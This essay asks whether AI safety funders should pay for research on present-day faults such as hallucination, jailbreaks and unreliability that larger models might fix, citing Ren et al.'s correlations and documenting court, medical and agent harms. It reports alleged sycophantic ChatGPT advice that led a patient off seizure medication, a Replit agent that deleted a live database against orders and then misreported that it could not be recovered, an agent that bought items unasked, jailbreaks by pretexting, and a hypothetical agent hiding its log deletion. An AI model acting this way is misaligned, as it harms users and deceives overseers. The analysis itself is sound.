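# Present-day harm as a reason to fund AI safety work that better models may make unnecessary

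## What is the argument, and what is it answering?

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of it concerns disasters that have not happened, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Other work concerns faults that people encounter every day in language models, the systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT. These models make things up, behave erratically, and can be persuaded to do things their developers trained them to refuse. Companies, governments, universities and philanthropic foundations pay for safety research, but their budgets are limited.

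Models have improved quickly as developers have made them bigger, and some researchers expect certain everyday faults to fade without any special effort. If they are right, a grant made today may pay for solving a problem that would soon have gone away anyway. One answer is that the faults hurt people in the meantime, and that a funder should care about those people whatever later models do.

### The faults, and what scale means

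A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. A student who asks for sources on a medieval battle might get five references with page numbers, two of them to books that don't exist.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions might include them in a story when the user asks it to play a retired chemist reminiscing about his work. In *Safetywashing*, a study of how researchers measure AI safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 1,405 human-written templates of this kind and an automated attack that computes a string of characters to add to the end of a request.

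Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Two systems can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. For example, two AI agents (systems that take actions through tools as well as producing text) might each issue a shop's refunds correctly in 95 cases out of 100. One fails only on orders in foreign currency, and when it fails it stops and asks a clerk. The other fails at random and pays the wrong customer. The first is more reliable because its failures are predictable and do less damage.

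Scale is the computing power, data and model size that go into training. Meta's Llama 3 came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Ren and colleagues combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score, which was 1.10 for the smaller version and 4.58 for the larger.

### The case for leaving some faults alone

Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability, and found that around half of the safety tests largely tracked ability. They connect this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that as computing power grows cheaper, AI methods that exploit more of it overtake methods that researchers tuned to do well on a fixed amount. They conclude that safety researchers should look ahead to the flaws of future models and "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through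 model scaling". They reason that if a test really measures a safety property, and scores on it rise with ability, then stronger models will probably have more of that property even if today's models do badly. Researchers' time is therefore better spent on problems that stronger models will still have.

The same team writes more bluntly in a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that such properties "can be left to capabilities researchers", whose job is to make models more capable. Part of their worry is that if AI systems start to automate AI research, safety work may get only a small amount of computing power, and it would be a waste to use it on goals that amount to making models smarter. In the discussion under the post, one of the team adds that funders as well as researchers should be asking which safety problems will persist as models scale.

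That phrase about capabilities researchers implies both that the faults will go away and that somebody else will remove them. One claim could be true without the other, and a funder needs to know about both.

The team's position is also more cautious than their slogan. They do not claim that a pattern in one set of models will hold for more capable ones, and they note that a well-known truthfulness test tracked ability less closely among weaker models. They accept that a test may miss the property it is meant to measure. They do not think more capable AI is safer overall, because a more knowledgeable model is more useful to someone building a weapon.

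Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, applied similar reasoning when choosing what to fund. (It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025; see Coefficient Giving (2025).) *TAIS RFP* (2025), its request for proposals in technical AI safety, lists 21 research areas and marks the favourites with a star, including "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment". To qualify in that area, applicants had to study competent failures, in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. Inputs on which models "merely hallucinate", misunderstand, or go astray while pursuing a harmless goal did not count.

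Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space and never to touch the audit logs. Deleting the logs because it misread a file path would be an incompetent failure, whereas deleting them because they are the largest files, and then editing the record of its own actions to hide the deletion, would be a competent one. Open Philanthropy concedes that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of failure. It prefers research on agents partly because a sequence of actions gives better evidence of a goal than a single answer does.

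The foundation justifies the criterion by saying it expects incompetent failures to resolve over time as developers make their models more capable. Under another heading, on preventing worst-case behaviour, it gives a second reason, that competent violations might be easier to rule out than the wider set of failures that includes hallucination. The second reason doesn't depend on models improving, so someone who expects hallucination to persist for decades could still accept it.

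The criterion was a condition of entry to one research area and a preference in some others, not a general refusal to fund work on hallucination. It also rests on an expectation that the call does not support with measurements. Ren and colleagues argue at length that verbal distinctions are a poor guide to what improves with scale, so they would presumably want that expectation tested.

The "wait for better models" position applies poorly to jailbreaks. Open Philanthropy gave them a star, and Ren and colleagues found that resistance to them did not rise with general ability. The foundation cared more about misbehaviour that nobody had tried to provoke than about deliberate attacks, so a project on users tricking chatbots was not its first choice. But the forecast that scale will solve the problem mostly concerns hallucination and some kinds of unreliability, so anyone who wants to fund jailbreak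 research can largely ignore it.

### The argument in four premises

To justify a grant for work that better models may make unnecessary, a funder needs four things to be true:

1. Current failures harm people now.
2. Research can reduce that harm before better models would.
3. The reduction is worth more than the other things the money could buy.
4. The reduction would not happen without the funder.

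The objection that later models will fix the problem does not refute the first premise. If someone takes the wrong dose of a drug in 2026 because a chatbot invented the figure, a model that gets the dose right in 2029 will not help them.

How the forecast bears on the second premise depends on timing. Suppose better models will remove a fault in three years. If a research project takes one year to find a fix and developers take another to adopt it, the research reduces harm for one year. If the project alone takes four years, it does not reduce the harm at all. So the forecast can be correct and the grant still worthwhile, provided the fix is in use well before better models remove the fault. A fault may also persist for a decade and still not be worth funding research on, because nobody has a promising idea for fixing it. The objection needs a timetable, but Ren and colleagues offer only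 a pattern across models, and Open Philanthropy offers only the phrase "over time".

The fourth premise is about counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a developer would have fixed the fault just as soon without the grant, the grant has no counterfactual impact, however good the research is.

Funders already think in roughly these terms. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the foundation's technical AI safety staff, mentions writing up possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability corresponds to whether research can reduce the harm in time, and importance to how much the reduction is worth. Neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem already receives relative to its size, is a rough guide to whether the funder's money would change anything.

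### The reply

A critic can accept that hallucinations hurt people today, and even that research could help soon, and still turn down the grant for either of two reasons.

One objection is that reducing present-day harm is worth little compared with reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, and existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An invented reference or a misdirected refund is small by comparison, and even many such errors add up to fairly little. A funder with a fixed budget who takes catastrophic risk seriously will want to know why any of the money should go to preventing them.

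The other is to dispute that the funder's money is needed. A chatbot that makes things up is a defective product, and the company selling it has a commercial reason to fix it. Ren and colleagues themselves say that fewer hallucinations would make language models more practical and reliable. On this view, a foundation that funds such work is paying for the company's product development.

The two points work well together. Someone who holds both can say, without contradiction, that research on the near-term problems of AI, such as bias, misinformation and unemployment, is highly valuable, and that a foundation should put its money elsewhere. Visible problems attract other people's attention, so they are likely to be less neglected, and existential risk matters far more. The effects also multiply. If a dollar spent on catastrophic risk does ten times as much good as a dollar of useful reliability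 work, and companies would have paid for half of that reliability work anyway, the reliability grant comes out twenty times worse. (Those figures are only there to show the arithmetic.)

This combined reply has two weaknesses. The judgement about size often relies on longtermism, the view that the long-run future of humanity should weigh heavily in what we do now. A funder who rejects longtermism can still think catastrophe is the bigger problem, since the deaths of a large share of the people now alive would be terrible on almost any view, but by a smaller margin. The judgement about neglectedness conflates two sources of money. Public concern may bring grants and university posts to a problem such as bias, whereas a company pays to fix what its customers complain about. Neither guarantees that a given failure gets the research it needs, and a widely reported problem can have few people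 working on its technical side, so neglectedness has to be checked separately for each failure.

### The dispute over what counts as AI safety

The disagreement about grants rests on an older one about what the field is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers and organisations often describe AI safety as wholly or mainly a matter of catastrophic harm from future systems, a view they call the Catastrophic Conception. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, gives the danger that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation as its first reason for existing. They contrast this view with the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under that definition, research on hallucination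 counts as safety research without further justification.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give several reasons for preferring the broader definition. Catastrophic and ordinary harms often share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text it learned from. Researchers can also run and check experiments more easily on systems that exist. Under the Catastrophic Conception, this work counts as safety research only if researchers also assume that their findings will carry over to future systems. Two papers could report much the same experiments, and only the one that mentioned future systems would qualify, which the pair call gatekeeping. They also fear that a definition confined to future catastrophe lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

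Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. They answer that work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives. This is a fair answer, but the funder still has to decide which work reduces more harm. Redefining the field lets hallucination research compete for funding, but whether it should win depends on the comparison in the third premise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that catastrophic work would not come out ahead, but they don't offer an estimate.

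Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar view by counting papers. They reviewed 383 works on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as systems that fail when some of their training data is mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes the papers on malevolent superintelligence. They argue for a plural conception of the field, because a narrow focus on existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field's work, and provokes resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the existential predictions.

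The count is weak evidence about funding. The search selected papers containing forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many on robustness. More seriously, a large literature on the faults of current systems suggests that somebody is already paying for this work, which weakens the claim that a new funder is needed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do expect a broader framing to bring more money into AI safety, and they say they don't mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

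In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender call wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI. They treat talk of extinction as a way for companies to misdirect regulators. Some of their concerns overlap with hallucination, especially their warning that people will mistake fluent synthetic text for reliable information, but many do not. A tool that makes deepfake pornography may be working as its user wants, and making it more reliable would make the harm worse. Hanna and Bender are writing for policymakers and the public, and they want regulation grounded in research on harms, including social science. It isn't clear that they would welcome a grant to a laboratory for reducing a chatbot's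 error rate.

The full argument is easier to piece together from several sources than to find in one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini come closest to stating it, saying that AI safety funders should be open to research that isn't presented as reducing catastrophic or existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh only imply it. Hanna and Bender insist on the present harm and dismiss the comparison with extinction, but they favor a different remedy. None of them argues that research can produce a fix before better models do, which is the premise that the advice to wait for scale puts in doubt.

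### Some money, or priority

People who disagree about this sometimes defend different conclusions. The weak claim is that work on present failures deserves some money, and the strong claim is that it deserves priority over work on catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the weak claim to funders and hint at the strong one. Hanna and Bender put present harms first without qualification, though as a matter of policy and public attention. Ren and colleagues, on the other side, could consistently accept the weak claim, because funders can "deemphasize" a problem without abandoning it.

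The two claims need different versions of the third premise. A foundation with $10 million for AI safety might rank its applications and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The weak claim requires one good project on hallucination to be better than the last application that would otherwise be funded, while the strong claim requires such projects to be better than the ones at the top. A foundation can think catastrophic risk is vastly more important and still find that its fortieth-best project on the subject is worth less than a very good one on something else.

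The objection from size therefore mainly weakens the strong claim. The objection that companies will pay anyway could undermine both claims, because a grant adds nothing if the work would have happened regardless, wherever that work ranks.

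## How much harm do these failures do now?

Few people deny that current failures hurt somebody, but a funder also needs to know how many people they hurt and how badly. The evidence on this mixes four things. An error rate is the share of answers or actions that go wrong in a test. A recorded incident is a documented failure in real use. An alleged injury is a claim, usually in a lawsuit, that a failure hurt a particular person. A proven injury is one that a court has found or the responsible party has admitted.

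Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose in 5 of 100 test questions about medicines, an error rate of 5%. Nobody was harmed, because researchers wrote the questions. If a patient posts a screenshot of a wrong dose, that is an incident whether or not he took the drug. If he took it, fell ill and sued, he is alleging an injury, but he still has to prove that the chatbot's answer caused it.

### Invented citations in court

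The best records concern invented legal citations, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case and judges publish what they find. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up, plus a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

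Vaquill found 587 American entries involving a lawyer, and only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. Where those entries gave a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of 250 Canadian proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. The same report cites a New York judge's complaint that these errors waste the time and money of the other side and the court.

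Some people have lost much more than time. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against a company, so it lost without a trial, after its lawyer had filed invented cases on three occasions. In one brief, 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. In October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She said she did not object to lawyers using AI, but she blamed this one for refusing to check its output. The harm to his client is proven, but the hallucination was only part of the cause.

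New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 entries in the American records, by Vaquill's count. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on Willison's weblog, points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer and calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have damaged so many of their cases. These people are unlikely to know how to look up a citation, and losing a case might mean losing a home or job.

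Even here the counts differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). British figures are even harder to combine. The barrister Matthew Lee lists 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but warns that they include suspected and disputed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) shows that this total includes other misuse. In one of the 25, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement designed to secure the highest sentence.

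Lee also admits that he was wrong in February 2025, when he knew of two or three British cases and expected the technology to improve so much that the problem would soon become insignificant. The count may have risen because more people are using the models and more judges are checking, so the rise doesn't show that models are getting worse, or even that they are failing to improve.

An error rate measures how often a tool fails, but not how many people the errors reach. The best-known study of AI legal research tools, by Magesh and colleagues (2025), found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, as UNC Law Library notes. Multiplying that rate by the number of filings would not give a meaningful estimate of how many errors reach people, because lawyers catch many errors before they file and the researchers chose the queries.

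### Wrong answers about news and the law

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded around 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as citing an article that did not support the claim, and it affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and out-of-date facts, affected 20%.

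The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate than the 45% figure often cited as one, though it also includes outdated information. The journalists graded answers and did not track readers, and nobody knows how many people believed a wrong answer or acted on it.

The same gap appears in a case with more obvious victims. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that New York City's official chatbot for business owners was giving illegal advice. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. A landlord who followed that advice would have harmed a tenant who had never used the chatbot and could not have traced the refusal to it. The reporters documented the wrong answers but did not find out how many landlords acted on them.

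### Medical advice in tests

Severity matters most in medicine, where a wrong answer may do anything from trivial harm to killing the patient. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts graded the harm that each possible recommendation could do. The worst model gave recommendations with the potential for severe harm in 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test the patient needed.

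"Hallucination" is the wrong term for those omissions, since a model that leaves out a test has not invented anything. Because of them, checking a chatbot's statements one by one would miss much of the danger. But the best models in Wu and colleagues' study did better on safety than the general physicians they were compared with. A strong model may help a patient who would otherwise see no doctor, though a patient who uses a weak model instead of a good doctor is worse off.

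In Draelos and colleagues (2025), doctors graded 888 answers that four chatbots gave to questions patients ask. They judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These were test answers, though, and a real patient might ignore a bad answer or misread a good one.

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain written descriptions of a medical problem and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. The participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. So a model's error rate when tested alone can badly understate how often its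 users go wrong, and reducing that rate further might do little for them.

### The death of Bowen Wan

The lawsuit closest to the argument's example of a wrong dose concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. She had lived with epilepsy for more than a decade and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. In November 2025 Amazon told her it was eliminating her job. She feared the drug was affecting her speech and that this would count against her in interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. She was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

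Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* summarises their complaint. They allege that the chatbot at first recommended medical supervision, but then drew up a plan, which no doctor approved, to cut her dose to zero in about 25 days. They also allege that it advised her to hide the change before an appointment on 29 January and praised her for refusing a blood test.

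As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, missing time and trouble remembering how she had got to bed. The chatbot allegedly said her brain was adjusting. On 9 February she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking, and according to the complaint it still encouraged her to continue. She took her last dose on about 10 February. The next day, in her last message, she asked about a pain in her head, and the chatbot replied that it was "not dangerous". The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February. A family friend found her body two days later while her parents watched from China on a video call.

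OpenAI had announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the estimated date of her death. The company called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that Wan had used an older version, that newer models are better at spotting when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the complaint. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she voiced concern about the reduction at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would never have recommended stopping a drug that was controlling her seizures, according to Rai's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT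 advice*. A post-mortem test found lamotrigine in her blood at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level.

The allegations were unproven when City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* appeared. No court had ruled on them, and OpenAI had not answered in court. Causation will be hard to establish. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with the condition each year, according to Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. The low drug level fits the parents' account, but it does not show that she would have lived if she had kept taking the full dose, or that she would have kept taking it without the chatbot.

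If the chatbot had no basis for calling a headache harmless two days after a seizure, that was a hallucination. Much of the rest of the complaint instead describes a chatbot that went along with what its user wanted, and the parents' proposed remedy reflects this. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they say advice on prescription drugs deserved the same hard limit.

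OpenAI's reply about older and newer models raises a problem both for people who say to wait for better models and for people who want to fund research. The family says that a company report from October 2025 found the newer GPT-5 safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, yet OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for four more months, according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*. If a newer model would have sent Wan to a doctor, the improvement existed but did not reach her. People go on using old models after better ones are released, and she needed the company to withdraw or restrict a product rather than do more research.

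### Other lawsuits over injury and death

OpenAI gave a similar answer in May 2026 to the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, saying that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. His mother says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that ChatGPT gave him false information and ignored the growing risk he faced.

In July a Florida pastor named Winters sued over chatbot advice that he says kept him from getting care. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes a message praising his "recliner-based micro-recovery". Quartz (2026) reports that when church members urged him to go to hospital, the chatbot allegedly told him that most people don't understand recovery at home. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI's spokesman said that blaming chatbots alone for such mishaps was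 misguided and could make it harder for people to use tools that help them.

Other suits concern suicide and delusion. In November 2025, lawyers filed cases for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too eager to please (Fortune, 2025). Two later suits allege harm to someone other than the user. One, filed in December 2025, concerns the murder-suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. The plaintiffs say that Soelberg was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). In the other, filed in April 2026, a woman says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

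Work on factual accuracy might have little effect on some of these cases, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion by agreeing with it or by writing a fluent document the user asked for. So not every alleged death should count as a harm that hallucination research could prevent.

State governments have sued as well. The Florida Attorney General has brought a case under the state's consumer protection law, and Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states allege harm to users. Adding these to the private suits could count the same users twice.

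### Agents that delete and buy

Agents can do damage even when nobody believes what they write. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company. Although he had told it to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new safeguards, including separating test databases from live ones.

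Lemkin's case involves both unreliability and hallucination, and the hallucination could have made the damage permanent. If he had believed the false statement that the data couldn't be restored, he might have given up on recovering it.

A smaller accident happened in February 2025, when Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to seek confirmation before a purchase. Both incidents are well established, since the companies accepted that something had gone wrong, and both losses were small.

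The cause of a third incident is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts could be right, because an agent that deletes things unexpectedly does more damage when it has broad permissions.

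This evidence isn't enough to calculate an accident rate. Companies have little reason to publish their agents' mistakes, and the egg incident made the news because it happened to a columnist. No court or regulator records these mistakes the way judges record invented citations in their opinions.

### Jailbreaks and misuse

People who get a model to help with a crime have good reason to hide it, so the public record comes mainly from AI companies and lawsuits. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers got round Claude's training by pretending to do legitimate security work. Anthropic gave no figure for the damage. It said Claude had sometimes hindered the attackers by hallucinating, claiming to have found passwords that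 did not work.

The lawsuit over Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16, involves a jailbreak by the victim himself. His parents say that he had learned to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). The company confirmed that the chat logs were genuine but said that they lacked the full context. It also conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as reported in Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). It is for a court to decide whether this fault caused his death.

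A lot of misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. If a model will write a convincing clinical report for anyone who asks, the stalker in the April case had no safeguards to bypass. A funder can therefore learn little from jailbreak success rates about how much misuse better defences would stop.

### Why nobody has a trustworthy total

The most obvious gap is under-reporting. UNC Law Library points out that the court records show only the cases in which someone got caught and the court said so. In medicine, there is no opposing lawyer to check what a chatbot says. A man who delays seeing a doctor because a chatbot told him his chest pain was muscular may never connect the resulting harm to that answer, and if he dies, his family may never see the conversation.

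Other errors make a count too high. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has 45 reports on one incident, a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account for violent chats without telling the police. Adding up reports would count that incident 45 times, and even counting it once requires deciding whether to classify it as an AI failure or a decision by people at OpenAI.

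Causation gets harder to judge as more people use the product. OpenAI says that over 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in 200 of them has epilepsy, that is 1.5 million people, and if one in 1,000 of those dies suddenly each year, there will be about 1,500 such deaths whatever the chatbot says. Some of these people will have asked about their medicines shortly before they died. Wan's case rests on much more than timing, but a count of users who died after a medical conversation would not show how many deaths the chatbot caused.

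The 300 million figure is also a poor measure of exposure, the number of uses in which a failure could hurt someone. It counts questions about vitamins together with questions about seizure drugs. To turn an error rate into an injury rate, a researcher would need to know how many conversations carried a risk of injury, how many answers were wrong and how many people acted on them. OpenAI may be able to estimate some of this from its logs, but outsiders can't.

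A net figure would also have to subtract the benefits. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes a news story about people using ChatGPT to win small claims cases. Nobody keeps a list of patients whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital. Gross harm matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for fewer errors, since a good fix would remove errors and leave the benefits in place. A fix that made models refuse all medical questions would remove some of the benefits along with some of the errors.

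Vendors' blogs have spread an estimate that AI hallucinations cost businesses worldwide $67.4 billion in 2024. The estimate comes with no explanation of which losses it covers or how they were measured, so funders should give it no weight.

### What order of magnitude the evidence supports

The documented cost of invented citations in court is probably in the millions or low tens of millions of dollars. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports just over $1.15 million in monetary sanctions, from an analysis of American cases. That leaves out much of the time that courts and opponents spend. If each of the 2,184 cases on Charlotin's list had cost as much as the fee award in New York, the total would be about $85 million over more than three years. That is a rough ceiling, since the New York lawyer kept offending after the court had warned him and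 most cases would have cost far less. These estimates exclude errors that nobody caught and the value of what people lost with their cases.

The number of deaths is much more uncertain. The suits described above allege that ChatGPT contributed to nine, including Soelberg's and his mother's, and there are suits against other companies too. No court has found that a chatbot caused any of the nine. That is too few to base an estimate on, but the deaths shouldn't be dismissed, particularly since the count includes only cases where families found the conversations and went to a lawyer.

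Estimating serious injuries from usage shows how wide the uncertainty is. If 300 million people a week ask about health, that is about 15.6 billion person-weeks a year. One serious injury in every 100 million would mean 156 injuries a year, and one in every million would mean 15,600. The lawsuits do not rule out either rate, and the medical studies don't show which is closer because they did not follow patients who acted on the advice. A funder can be confident of thousands of recorded harms, most of them minor. Any figure for serious injuries, from the low hundreds to the tens of thousands a year, is a guess about unrecorded cases, and so is the case for a grant that is worth making only at the top of that range.

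## Do larger models make these failures go away?

The forecast behind waiting for better models combines two claims: that a model becomes more truthful or reliable simply because it is bigger, and that the models on sale in 2029 will be better than today's, for whatever reason. The second could be true without the first, because developers also change how they train their models and what safeguards they put around them. A fault might shrink because a company spent two years working on it, rather than on its own as models grew.

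Comparing old models with new ones therefore can't show the effect of scale. The cleanest test is to compare models that were trained the same way and differ only in size, and few of the studies below come close to that.

### Measuring whether a fault tracks ability

Ren and colleagues based their advice about scale on a three-step calculation. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They arranged the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely scattered scores would not count for more than the others.

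They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation in the grid. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its rescaled test scores, each multiplied by the weight for that test. For model i, this is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the grid and PC₁ is the list of twelve weights. An average model scores 0.

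The last step was to compare the models' capabilities scores with their scores on a safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measures how similarly the two sets of scores rank the models, from 100% for identical orders to −100% for opposite ones. For n models the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The ranks differ by one for two of the models, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

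The capabilities correlation measures how closely models' scores on a safety test track their ability. Ren and colleagues scored safety tests so that a higher number meant a safer model, and they treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They also correlated safety scores with training compute instead of ability, for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

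| Test | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy on one knowledge test) | not reported |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Automated jailbreaks, first set | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Automated jailbreaks, second set | −28.4% | −9.2% |

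These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. They still matter because they are the main measurements behind the advice to wait for better models.

The TruthfulQA result supports that advice, but it is narrower than it seems. The test has 817 questions about things people often get wrong, and in the version Ren and colleagues used, the model picks an answer from a list. More knowledgeable models are better at rejecting myths, but that doesn't show they are less likely to make up a court case, where there is no list to choose from.

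Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Whether it appeared to improve with scale depended on the formula used to measure it. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, also rewards accuracy, so it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better). Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A researcher who looked only at the Brier score would have concluded that scale was fixing calibration.

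In this test, sycophancy means repeating the answer the user seems to prefer. It got worse as models became more capable, which is relevant to the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death.

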